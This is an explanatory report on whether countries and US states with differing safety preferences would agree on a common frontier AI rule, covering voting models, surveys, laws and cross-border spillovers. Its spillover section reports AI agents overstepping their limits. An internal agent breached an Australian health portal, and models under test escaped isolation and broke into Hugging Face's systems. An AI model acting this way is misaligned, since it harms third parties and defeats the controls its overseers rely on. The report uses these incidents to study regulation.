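# Would Countries Agree on a Common Frontier AI Safety Rule? Differing Preferences, Cross-Border Spillovers and Majority Support

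## What a common frontier AI rule is, and what decides its chances

A common frontier AI rule is a safety requirement that several countries, or several states within one country, adopt together for the most capable AI systems. It might require companies to test a model before release, report serious incidents, or protect the model from theft. No such rule exists worldwide. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that countries have yet to set a common baseline for AI safety and that their regulatory thresholds differ widely. It reports that only 7 of the 193 United Nations member states took part in all of seven major recent AI governance initiatives, and that 118 took part in none.

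Would jurisdictions that want different levels of AI safety accept one rule? Each of them benefits when the others are careful, which could make them more or less willing to accept it. A country that suffers from its neighbour's carelessness has a reason to want a rule that binds the neighbour. But if the neighbour is already cautious, the country has less reason to sign because it benefits without a rule, and it may even lose if the common rule lets the neighbour relax.

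### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the same group and defines general-purpose systems as those that can do a wide variety of tasks. A law on pre-release testing of frontier AI would cover a company's newest flagship model but not its spam filter.

A jurisdiction is a country, a US state or the European Union when it sets its own AI rules. California, for example, is one when it requires AI companies to report incidents. A jurisdiction "wants" what its government would choose, a shorthand that leaves out a good deal of domestic disagreement.

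Strictness is how much safety effort a rule requires, and the models treat it as a single number. For pre-release testing, 0 might stand for no tests and 10 for months of testing by outside evaluators who can block the release. A single number leaves out much of what is in a law, but modellers use one because they could solve very little otherwise. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models companies rather than countries, combines all safety considerations into one such number.

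A jurisdiction's preferred strictness, written *t*, is how strict it would make its rule if it counted only the rule's effects on itself. For example, a country might choose two weeks of pre-release testing because a third week would cost its AI companies more than it would save its own residents.

A spillover is an effect of one jurisdiction's rule on people in another. Economists who study federations use the word in nearly the same way. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, apply it to public goods that bring benefits or costs to residents of neighbouring jurisdictions. For example, suppose the United States forces its companies to better guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so the rule makes a hospital in Brazil a little safer from attackers with a stolen model,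 which is a positive spillover. If strict American testing instead drives a developer to move its riskiest work to a country with laxer rules, the spillover on people there is negative. Spillover strength, written β, is the benefit a jurisdiction gets from one more unit of strictness in another, so β = 0 means there is no spillover.

Free riding means doing less because others' efforts already provide the benefit. A country free rides on incident reporting when it learns from the reports that foreign companies must file but spares its own companies the work of filing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this incentive as one reason safety measures aren't adopted even when everyone involved agrees they would help.

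The no-agreement outcome is the set of rules jurisdictions choose separately when there is no common rule. One might require outside testing before release, another might accept the company's own tests, and a third might require nothing.

### Four forms of a common rule

Harmonisation means making the rules of several jurisdictions the same or bringing them within common limits. People also use the word for deals in which each side keeps its own rule and accepts the other's checks. These deals are very different, as an invented example with five jurisdictions shows. Jurisdictions A to E prefer strictness levels of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. In this example, each adopts its preferred level unless an agreement requires a different one, in which case it moves only as far as it must.

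| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| Uniform rule at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Minimum standard at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Permitted range, 3 to 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 24 |
| Mutual recognition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

A uniform rule requires every jurisdiction to adopt the same strictness, no higher and no lower. A rule set at 4 raises strictness in A and B but lowers it in D and E, and the group's total safety effort falls from 25 to 20. This is probably not what most people picture when they hear "common safety rule".

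A minimum standard is a common floor that each jurisdiction may exceed. Set at the same number, 4, it raises A and B and leaves D and E unchanged. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the EU AI Act as raising the floor on safety practices through its duties of evaluation, mitigation and reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk. That floor binds companies, whereas a minimum standard among jurisdictions binds the governments that write the rules for companies. This is harder to enforce, so some proposals add an inspector. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposed International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would certify whether states comply with international standards, and likens the approach to the EU's practice of barring non-compliant AI systems from its market.

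A permitted range has a floor and a ceiling. With limits of 3 and 7, A rises from 2 to 3, E drops from 9 to 7, and the three in between stay where they are. The ceiling on safety would probably be defended by companies that sell in every market, and by governments that suspect a neighbour's elaborate testing regime is also a trade barrier.

Floors and ranges are compromises between full centralisation and separate choice. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2001), in *Institutional Rules for Federations*, compared several such compromises. They found that "flexible unions" and federal mandates, under which both levels of government help to provide a public good, typically do better than complete centralisation and are politically feasible. That result concerns public spending, so it is only a reason to take the looser forms seriously for AI.

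Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction keeps its own rule and accepts the others' checks. If a model has passed the pre-release tests in C, D lets it onto the market without repeating them. The numbers in the table stay the same, but models that have passed only A's tests may now be sold in E, so the protection E's residents actually get can fall well below the 9 set in its law. A cautious government would recognise only checks that it considers equivalent to its own. Mutual recognition is mostly hypothetical for AI so far. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), standards, certification and assurance schemes are multiplying without mutual recognition agreements between them.

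### The median jurisdiction

Suppose the five have already decided on a uniform rule and now choose its number by majority vote, two numbers at a time. Which number wins?

The standard answer assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one best point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. If we ignore spillovers for now, each jurisdiction's best point is its own *t*. The median jurisdiction is the one in the middle when jurisdictions are ranked by preferred strictness, which here is C, at 4.

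In a vote between 4 and any higher number, 4 wins three votes out of five, because A, B and C all have their best points at 4 or below and the higher number is further from what they want. Against any lower number, 4 wins the votes of C, D and E, whose best points are all at 4 or above. So 4 beats every other number on the scale. It makes no difference how far the others' best points are from 4, so the result would be the same if E wanted 10 instead of 9.

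The rule that wins a majority vote may not be the one that minimizes the group's total loss. If each jurisdiction's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and its preferred point, the five losses total 39 at a rule of 4 and 34 at a rule of 5, the average of the five preferences. Yet 4 beats 5 by three votes to two, because votes don't reflect how much D and E would lose. In *On Public Spending and Economic Unions*, Broner, Martin and Ventura (2021) criticize common fiscal rules in an economic union on the same grounds, that they are shaped by the median country's preferences and not by efficiency.

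The result can also arise without voting in pairs. *Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure in which each participant chooses either to submit a proposal or to vote. With an odd number of participants, there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices that no participant wants to depart from alone. In that equilibrium, the median participant proposes the point it most prefers and everyone else votes.

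If a jurisdiction benefits from spillovers from other jurisdictions' strictness, it wants a common rule above its own *t*, because a stricter common rule also increases the benefit it receives from the others. In the simplest models, where β is the same for all, every jurisdiction's best point moves up by the same amount, so C stays in the middle and the winning rule is stricter than 4.

Whether one rule can beat every alternative in a majority vote depends mostly on two conditions. The first is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each government has a favorite level of strictness and likes a rule less the further it is from that level. A government might instead prefer both a strict testing rule and no rule to a weak one, because it thinks a weak rule costs money and catches nothing. The second condition is that proposals differ along a single dimension. If they can trade more testing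 against weaker protection of model weights, there is usually no package that beats all the others.

### Support for what, compared with what?

The median result ranks uniform rules against one another. It does not show whether the winning rule beats having no rule, because the no-agreement outcome is five different numbers rather than a single point on the scale.

If β is zero and nobody saves money by having the same rule as the neighbours, every jurisdiction already has the rule it wants without an agreement. A uniform rule at 4 changes nothing for C and makes the other four worse off. It therefore loses to no agreement by four votes to none, with C indifferent, even though it beats every other number. With strong enough spillovers, the uniform rule can win instead.

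The form of the rule matters as much as the alternative to it. E has a strong reason to oppose a uniform rule at 4, which would cut its strictness by more than half, but no reason to oppose a floor at 4, which would make A and B stricter and leave E's own rule unchanged. Both proposals would raise A from 2 to 4, but if A benefits from the strictness of D and E, it should prefer the floor, because those two would keep their rules.

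So we learn almost nothing from a report that a government "supports harmonisation" unless we know which form it has in mind and what it expects to happen otherwise. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, accounts for this by describing whether each jurisdiction considers global harmonisation desirable and on what terms.

Opinion surveys have the same gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates public support for different designs of AI regulation, by aim (safety or innovation), authority (government or technology firms) and level (international or national). Safety regulation led by governments through international collaboration has the most support, with fairly high agreement between respondents in China, in Germany and the United Kingdom, and in the United States. That is good news for anyone who wants a common rule, but it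 doesn't show which number respondents would choose. A respondent in Shanghai and one in Ohio can both favour international safety regulation while one wants a 3 and the other an 8.

### Where the models come from

Economists built these tools to study federations and international unions. They asked which level of government should provide a public good, and when countries with different preferences should set policy jointly. The tools apply fairly well to AI, where preferences also differ and effects also cross borders.

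Few published models make the transfer directly. *AI Regulation*, a comparative law-and-economics study of federal systems, compares the benefits of centralised and decentralised AI regulation in the EU and the United States. It finds that risk preferences clearly differ between the two, and that harmful spillovers are more likely in the United States. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model a game in which governments decide whether to regulate and companies comply, evade or leave the market. They think a globally harmonised regime is unlikely in the short to medium term. Neither study counts votes for a proposed rule.

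Most formal models from 2026 address a different question, whether rivals can agree to slow down. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries consider pausing frontier development, and each joins only if the pause is better for it than the race it would otherwise face. The pause can hold as long as each country's gain from it covers the cost of enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. In Gan's illustrative calibration, this condition is met through month 18.9. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also models two states, which either race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing is in each state's own interest if that state considers losing control harmful enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms instead of states, each choosing its speed of development at every date.

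These papers are useful because they compare a deal with what happens without one. But they model two players, who have no median or majority, choosing between racing and pausing rather than a level of strictness from 0 to 10. No published model appears to have many jurisdictions voting on one frontier AI rule, so answering the question requires applying older models and checking where they don't fit.

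### The order of work

Judging a proposal takes six steps, and their order matters because a vote count can't be interpreted until we know what each voter compares the proposal with.

1. Establish preferences. Estimate the strictness each jurisdiction would choose for its own sake, from its laws and conduct more than from its speeches.
2. Work out the spillovers, both their sign and their size. CFG, a European think tank, likewise puts cross-border effects first among the four factors that decide which AI issues need international cooperation.
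3. Compare the proposal with no agreement, separately for each jurisdiction. The question is whether it ends up better off than under the rules that it and the others would choose alone.
4. Vary the form. A jurisdiction that rejects a uniform rule may accept a floor at the same number, or a range around it.
5. Apply the decision procedure. A majority vote between numbers favours the median jurisdiction, a unanimity requirement hands a veto to the most reluctant one, and a treaty lets anyone stay outside.
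6. Check the assumptions: that one number can describe a safety rule, that preferences have a single peak, that governments know roughly what they want, and that those who sign will comply.

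## Finding out how strict each jurisdiction wants to be

In the example with jurisdictions A to E, we knew how strict each one wanted to be. No real government publishes a number for its preferred strictness, so someone has to estimate it from public surveys, laws in force, and the positions governments take in negotiations.

Governments vote on common rules, so we need to measure how strict each government wants them to be. Laws and negotiating positions come from governments, but they are hard to compare because each law covers different companies and each negotiation involves different bargaining. Surveys cover only the public, but researchers can use them to ask people in Brazil and Germany the same question.

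### What the public wants

The most useful survey for comparing countries is *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. For it, the polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each country had at least 2,000 respondents, with quotas for age, gender and education.

The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated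 both from 1 to 7.

Safety had by far the largest effect. Across all seven countries, a proposal aimed at safety was 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. Government authority and international scope each added 2.9 points. The table gives the effects by country, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
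|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

Adding up the study's coefficients gives the predicted chance that respondents pick each of the eight possible combinations over the other option in the pair. A combination people neither like nor dislike would score 50%.

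| Aim, authority, level | All seven | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 59% | 54% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Safety, government, national | 56% | 58% | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| Safety, firms, international | 56% | 43% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Safety, firms, national | 53% | 47% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Innovation, government, international | 47% | 53% | 44% | 43% | 43% |
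| Innovation, government, national | 44% | 57% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Innovation, firms, international | 44% | 42% | 39% | 38% | 40% |
| Innovation, firms, national | 41% | 46% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Government-led safety regulation through international collaboration, the most popular design overall, scores above 50% in every column. But in China it ranks third, behind both designs that leave authority with the national government, including the one that puts innovation first. Chinese respondents care mostly about who is in charge, while German, British and American respondents care mostly about whether the aim is safety or innovation.

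If the rules stay national but keep their safety aim and government authority, support hardly changes in the United States, falls by three or four points in Germany and Britain, and rises by four in China. The lowest support among these four countries rises from 54% to 58%. So a common rule that each government writes into its own law might win support more easily than an international regulator.

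Someone who picks safety over innovation in a survey doesn't pay more for software or lose a job as a result, so the results probably overstate how much safety people would accept if they faced those consequences.

The survey also didn't ask about frontier AI. The preference for international rules was 5.0 points in warfare, 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. If people want international rules where they can see harm crossing borders, their preference for frontier AI might be closer to the one for warfare, but this is a guess. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, but dropping them makes the preferences slightly stronger, so this is probably a minor problem.

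The choice of question matters more. When the survey asked whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents had the highest average agreement of the seven countries, at 5.59 out of 7, ahead of the United Kingdom at 5.54 and the United States at 5.40. But they also put the least weight on safety over innovation, so a report that cites only one of these results could rank China first or last.

### What the laws require

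A law is better evidence of what a government will accept, because companies have to comply with it and legislators have to face the companies' objections.

The three American state laws on frontier AI cover nearly the same companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that each applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and have no computing threshold.

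| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Documentation for all; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
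| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
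| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | The New York duties plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion; labels on AI-generated content | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service, fines under other laws | In force since August 2023, labelling rules since September 2025 |
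| US federal government, White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Voluntary since September 2026 |

The penalties differ much more than the duties. A company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue risks up to $300 million for a violation in the EU and up to $1 million in California. These are maximums, and the difference between them wouldn't matter if regulators never fined anyone. Private parties can't sue under the frontier AI laws in Illinois and New York, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, so much depends on how keen each state's attorney general is to enforce them.

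Illinois modelled its act largely on California's and New York's, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes, so the three laws are not independent measurements of how strict each state wants to be. Where California and New York differ, DLA Piper (2026) finds that Illinois legislators generally chose the more robust version. For example, they adopted California's whistleblower protections, which New York's act lacks. They also added the yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States. We can learn more about what Illinois wants from the audit and the choices between versions than from the text it copied.

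The same duties also carry different economic risks for different jurisdictions. Most of the large American developers are headquartered in California, so its legislature accepted a risk to local jobs and tax revenue that legislators in Illinois mostly avoided. If the two states' laws were identical, California's would be stronger evidence of a preference for safety.

It is even harder to tell how strict a jurisdiction wants to be when it has no law. California's act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and anyone in Texas can read them, so Texas can benefit without passing a law of its own. If Texas does pass one, that law shows only what it wants beyond what other jurisdictions already do.

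A jurisdiction sometimes lacks a law because someone blocked the bill. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its sponsor then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. The win doesn't prove that Utah's voters wanted the bill, but it would be wrong to record Utah as a state that wants no rule.

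Industry lobbies both for and against strict AI rules. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill this year, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Illinois, OpenAI backed an AI safety bill that trade groups opposed (da Costa, *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). A large company may support a strict rule because it cares about safety, or because smaller rivals would find the rule harder to meet. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned about the second motive (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Lobbying can therefore make a law weaker or stricter than the government would otherwise have chosen.

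### The White House Accord

The US federal government is the hardest jurisdiction in the table to judge because it has asked companies for a lot but required very little. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

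The one-page document sets out four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

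On paper, the accord is close to what Illinois requires, and it goes further on board oversight. A scoring system that counted duties would therefore rank the federal government near the top among American jurisdictions. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could hire six different auditors, each using a different method. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Baker Botts quotes Trump describing it as "morally binding".

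The accord still has some value. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The text also leaves room for a law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Other federal measures follow the same approach. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said after the first meeting that the group had set out a path to ensure companies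 implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group's charter reportedly also includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Keith notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December. If we measure strictness by what a rule demands, federal strictness is close to zero. The administration apparently wants companies to take safety measures but doesn't want to compel them. We can't tell from the accord what the administration would do if companies stopped.

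### When a government and its public disagree

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds that, of the major powers' approaches, the American one matches public preferences worst. The study describes this approach as prioritizing innovation, letting companies regulate themselves, and setting rules nationally. It is the least popular combination overall, and American respondents would pick it 40% of the time, against 60% for government-led safety regulation.

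However, the survey took place nine months before the accord, whose stated aim is safety. If we reclassify the federal approach as "safety, firms and national", its predicted support among Americans rises to 57%, which closes most of the gap and leaves it three points below the top. This reclassification is probably too generous, because the accord is only part of federal policy. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

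The survey suggests that Americans give safety more weight relative to innovation than their government's policy did in 2025. It can't show that they want a stricter rule than the accord, because it included no question about how strict a rule should be.

A government's preferences probably differ somewhat from its public's in any jurisdiction. Among the study's respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, the preference for safety over innovation is 8.5 points weaker than among those with none of these, and the preference for government over company authority is 8.6 points stronger. Most ministers and senior officials have all three characteristics.

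The public's preference still matters for a vote on a common rule, because it can change the government. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combines two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on model testing. Still, a House bill with incident reporting and audit requirements is already being revised for the new Congress. An estimate of American preferences from 2026 could be out of date by the middle of 2027, so every estimate should be dated.

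### What governments say in negotiations

Negotiating positions have one advantage over surveys and national laws because they concern a common rule. But a government chooses its position to influence the outcome, so the position may not match how strict a rule the government wants.

Suppose A to E each announce a preferred strictness and the rule is the average of the five announcements. If all are honest, the rule is 5. If only E exaggerates, announcing 10 when it wants 9, the rule rises from 5 to 5.2. If only A does, announcing 0 when it wants 2, the rule falls from 5 to 4.6. Both have a reason to exaggerate, and an observer who believed their announcements would think they were further apart than they are.

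If the rule is the median of the announcements, governments gain nothing by exaggerating. E can announce 10 and A can announce 0, and the rule stays at 4. B could move the median only by announcing a number above 4, which would push the rule further from the 3 it wants. Real negotiations rarely use either formula, but whenever a compromise falls between the opening positions, governments have a reason to open with an extreme one.

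Refusals to sign are ambiguous too. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign a declaration that China signed. The American vice president warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on national security. Anyone who only counted signatures would conclude that the two countries want equally strict rules and that China wants stricter ones.

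A government reveals more about how strict it wants to be when its position requires it to give something up. Offering to let foreign inspectors into its own AI companies is stronger evidence that it wants strict rules than calling for inspections in general.

### From evidence to a ranking

A comparison of how strict jurisdictions want to be should start with one duty, or a small group of related duties, because a jurisdiction can be strict about audits and relaxed about security. The next step is to compare jurisdictions in pairs, ranking one as stricter than the other only where the evidence clearly supports it.

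The American states are fairly easy to rank by strictness. Illinois ranks above California and New York because it has nearly all of their duties and also requires an audit. California and New York tie because New York has higher fines for repeat violations, while California protects whistleblowers. The federal government ranks below all three because its requirements are voluntary.

The survey ranking also needs ties, because the standard errors are too large to separate the United Kingdom from Germany, the United States from South Africa, or India from China on the preference for safety. Brazil ranks alone between the last two pairs, so the middle public of the seven is either the American or the South African one.

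China is the hardest major power to rank. Suppose only the EU, the US federal government and China vote, and the EU wants a stricter rule than the United States, as both its laws and the survey suggest. Chinese law looks strict because it requires a security assessment before some public services launch, but much of that assessment concerns the content the services produce, and the Chinese public gives safety over innovation the least weight of the seven. The median jurisdiction is China if it belongs between the other two, the EU if China is stricter than both, and the United States if China is less strict than both. More evidence about China would therefore help far more than working out whether the EU wants an 8 or a 9.

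This is also why a ranking is safer than a set of numbers. Two analysts can disagree about whether Illinois is a 5 or a 7 and still agree that it is stricter than California. The median doesn't depend on how far away the other jurisdictions are, so an error about one of them matters only if it moves that jurisdiction to the other side of the median. In the example with five jurisdictions, if B wants 5 instead of 3, B becomes the median and the winning rule rises from 4 to 5.

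Even a correct ranking shows only which jurisdiction is the median, not how strict a rule it wants, so the estimate of that strictness deserves the most care.

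## Working out how one jurisdiction's safety effort affects the others

A ranking by preferred strictness shows what each jurisdiction wants for its own sake. To predict how it would vote on a common rule, we also need to know what it gains or loses from the rules of the others. For any safety measure, that means asking three questions:

1. Does the measure help people in other jurisdictions or harm them?
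2. How large is the effect?
3. How do the efforts of several jurisdictions combine? Two countries' efforts might add up, or one country's care might be wasted as long as the other is careless.

The answers differ between measures, so this too is best done one duty at a time.

### Two incidents from 2026

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending as its task. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

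The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the Australian government didn't learn of the breach for almost three months.

| Stage of the delay | Length | Who could have shortened it |
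|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | Up to 54 days | The US or California, by requiring closer monitoring of internal models |
| From then until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 29 days | The US, California or Australia, by requiring prompt notice |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 days | Australia |

OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so the state or the federal government was best placed to require safeguards on its internal models. Australia could have secured the portal better, but it had no rule requiring the company to report the breach. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify.

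The second incident came in July, when several models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that its agents also accessed other companies' systems.

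Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this breach is better evidence of harm between US states than between countries. California could have required stronger containment, but its frontier AI law, which was already in force, doesn't prescribe how to isolate a model during a test.

Both incidents involved internal models, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have prevented either. The July breach also happened during a safety evaluation. A government that requires more tests of dangerous capabilities without requiring companies to contain the models they test could increase the risk to neighbouring countries.

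### How a stricter rule can help other jurisdictions

The most obvious benefit of one country's safety effort to others is that fewer incidents reach them. The Medicare breach is good evidence that carelessness in one country can harm another, but it doesn't show that a stricter rule would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had controls in July, and its models got around them. A legal duty would have helped only if it had led to better controls than OpenAI chose, which is plausible given the warning signs it missed.

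Foreign customers can also benefit when a company makes its product safer to satisfy its home government. If the company sells the same model everywhere, a hospital in Kenya gets whatever safeguards California required. This argument is based on how companies usually sell software, not on measurements. A company that finds a safeguard expensive could switch it off wherever the law doesn't require it.

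There is better evidence that countries can also share test methods and findings. After the July breach, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Regulators anywhere can learn from both. However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13, although the first warning signs came weeks before the breach.

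Governments share findings too. Cyber Daily reports that the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly advised organisations to patch faster because AI is shortening the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation.

That shorter time means a shared finding can also do harm. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* reports that in October an OpenAI model helped uncover critical flaws in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and that governments and companies rushed to fix them. The discovery helped everyone who patched in time, but it may have hurt those who were slower, because attackers could also learn about the flaws.

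### How a stricter rule can harm them

A strict rule might drive AI development to places with laxer rules. Economists call this leakage, and a company that moves to escape a rule is engaging in regulatory arbitrage. Companies have an interest in warning about leakage, so their warnings are weak evidence that it would happen.

The best-known warning came from OpenAI's chief executive, who said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this as an example of how companies argue against regulation. OpenAI still sells its products in the EU now that the act's duties for its models are in force. That makes the threat look less credible, although legislators didn't finish the act until 2024 and the threat may have influenced them.

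If a rule covers only development that takes place in the EU, a developer can escape it by moving its laboratory from Paris to Dubai, but to escape a rule that covers every model sold in the EU, it has to give up its European customers. Leakage should therefore be a bigger problem for rules about internal models, which the company doesn't sell, than for rules about products.

Researchers repeat the warning with little more support. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call the problem "regulatory flight" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Their only citation for it is a 2023 policy paper.

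The best data come from environmental regulation. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. AI companies may react differently, because a developer with data centres in several countries can shift a training run between them, whereas a chemical plant is expensive to move. But the developer can't easily move its researchers, and new data centres take years to build. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, which goes further than the review's finding of small effects.

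A stricter safety rule's positive spillover can turn negative through leakage, when projects move to countries with laxer rules. Suppose a country has ten risky AI projects, each of which causes 1 unit of expected harm to the rest of the world. A stricter rule cuts this to 0.8, so the total falls from 10 to 8 if every project stays. But a project that moves to a lax country causes 1.5 units. If two projects move, the total is 9.4, which is still an improvement. If three move, it is 10.1, slightly worse than without the rule.

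These numbers are invented, but in general leakage reduces a rule's benefit and has to be large to turn it into a net harm. Someone who opposes a rule because of leakage therefore needs to show how many projects would move and how much more dangerous they would become.

A strict rule might also let a rival country take the lead in AI. Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it is wrong, partly because leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, according to figures he takes largely from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. If a lead disappears within about a year, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to keep it. But a government could also see the same figures as a reason to avoid strict rules, because with a gap of 2% even a short delay might let a rival overtake it.

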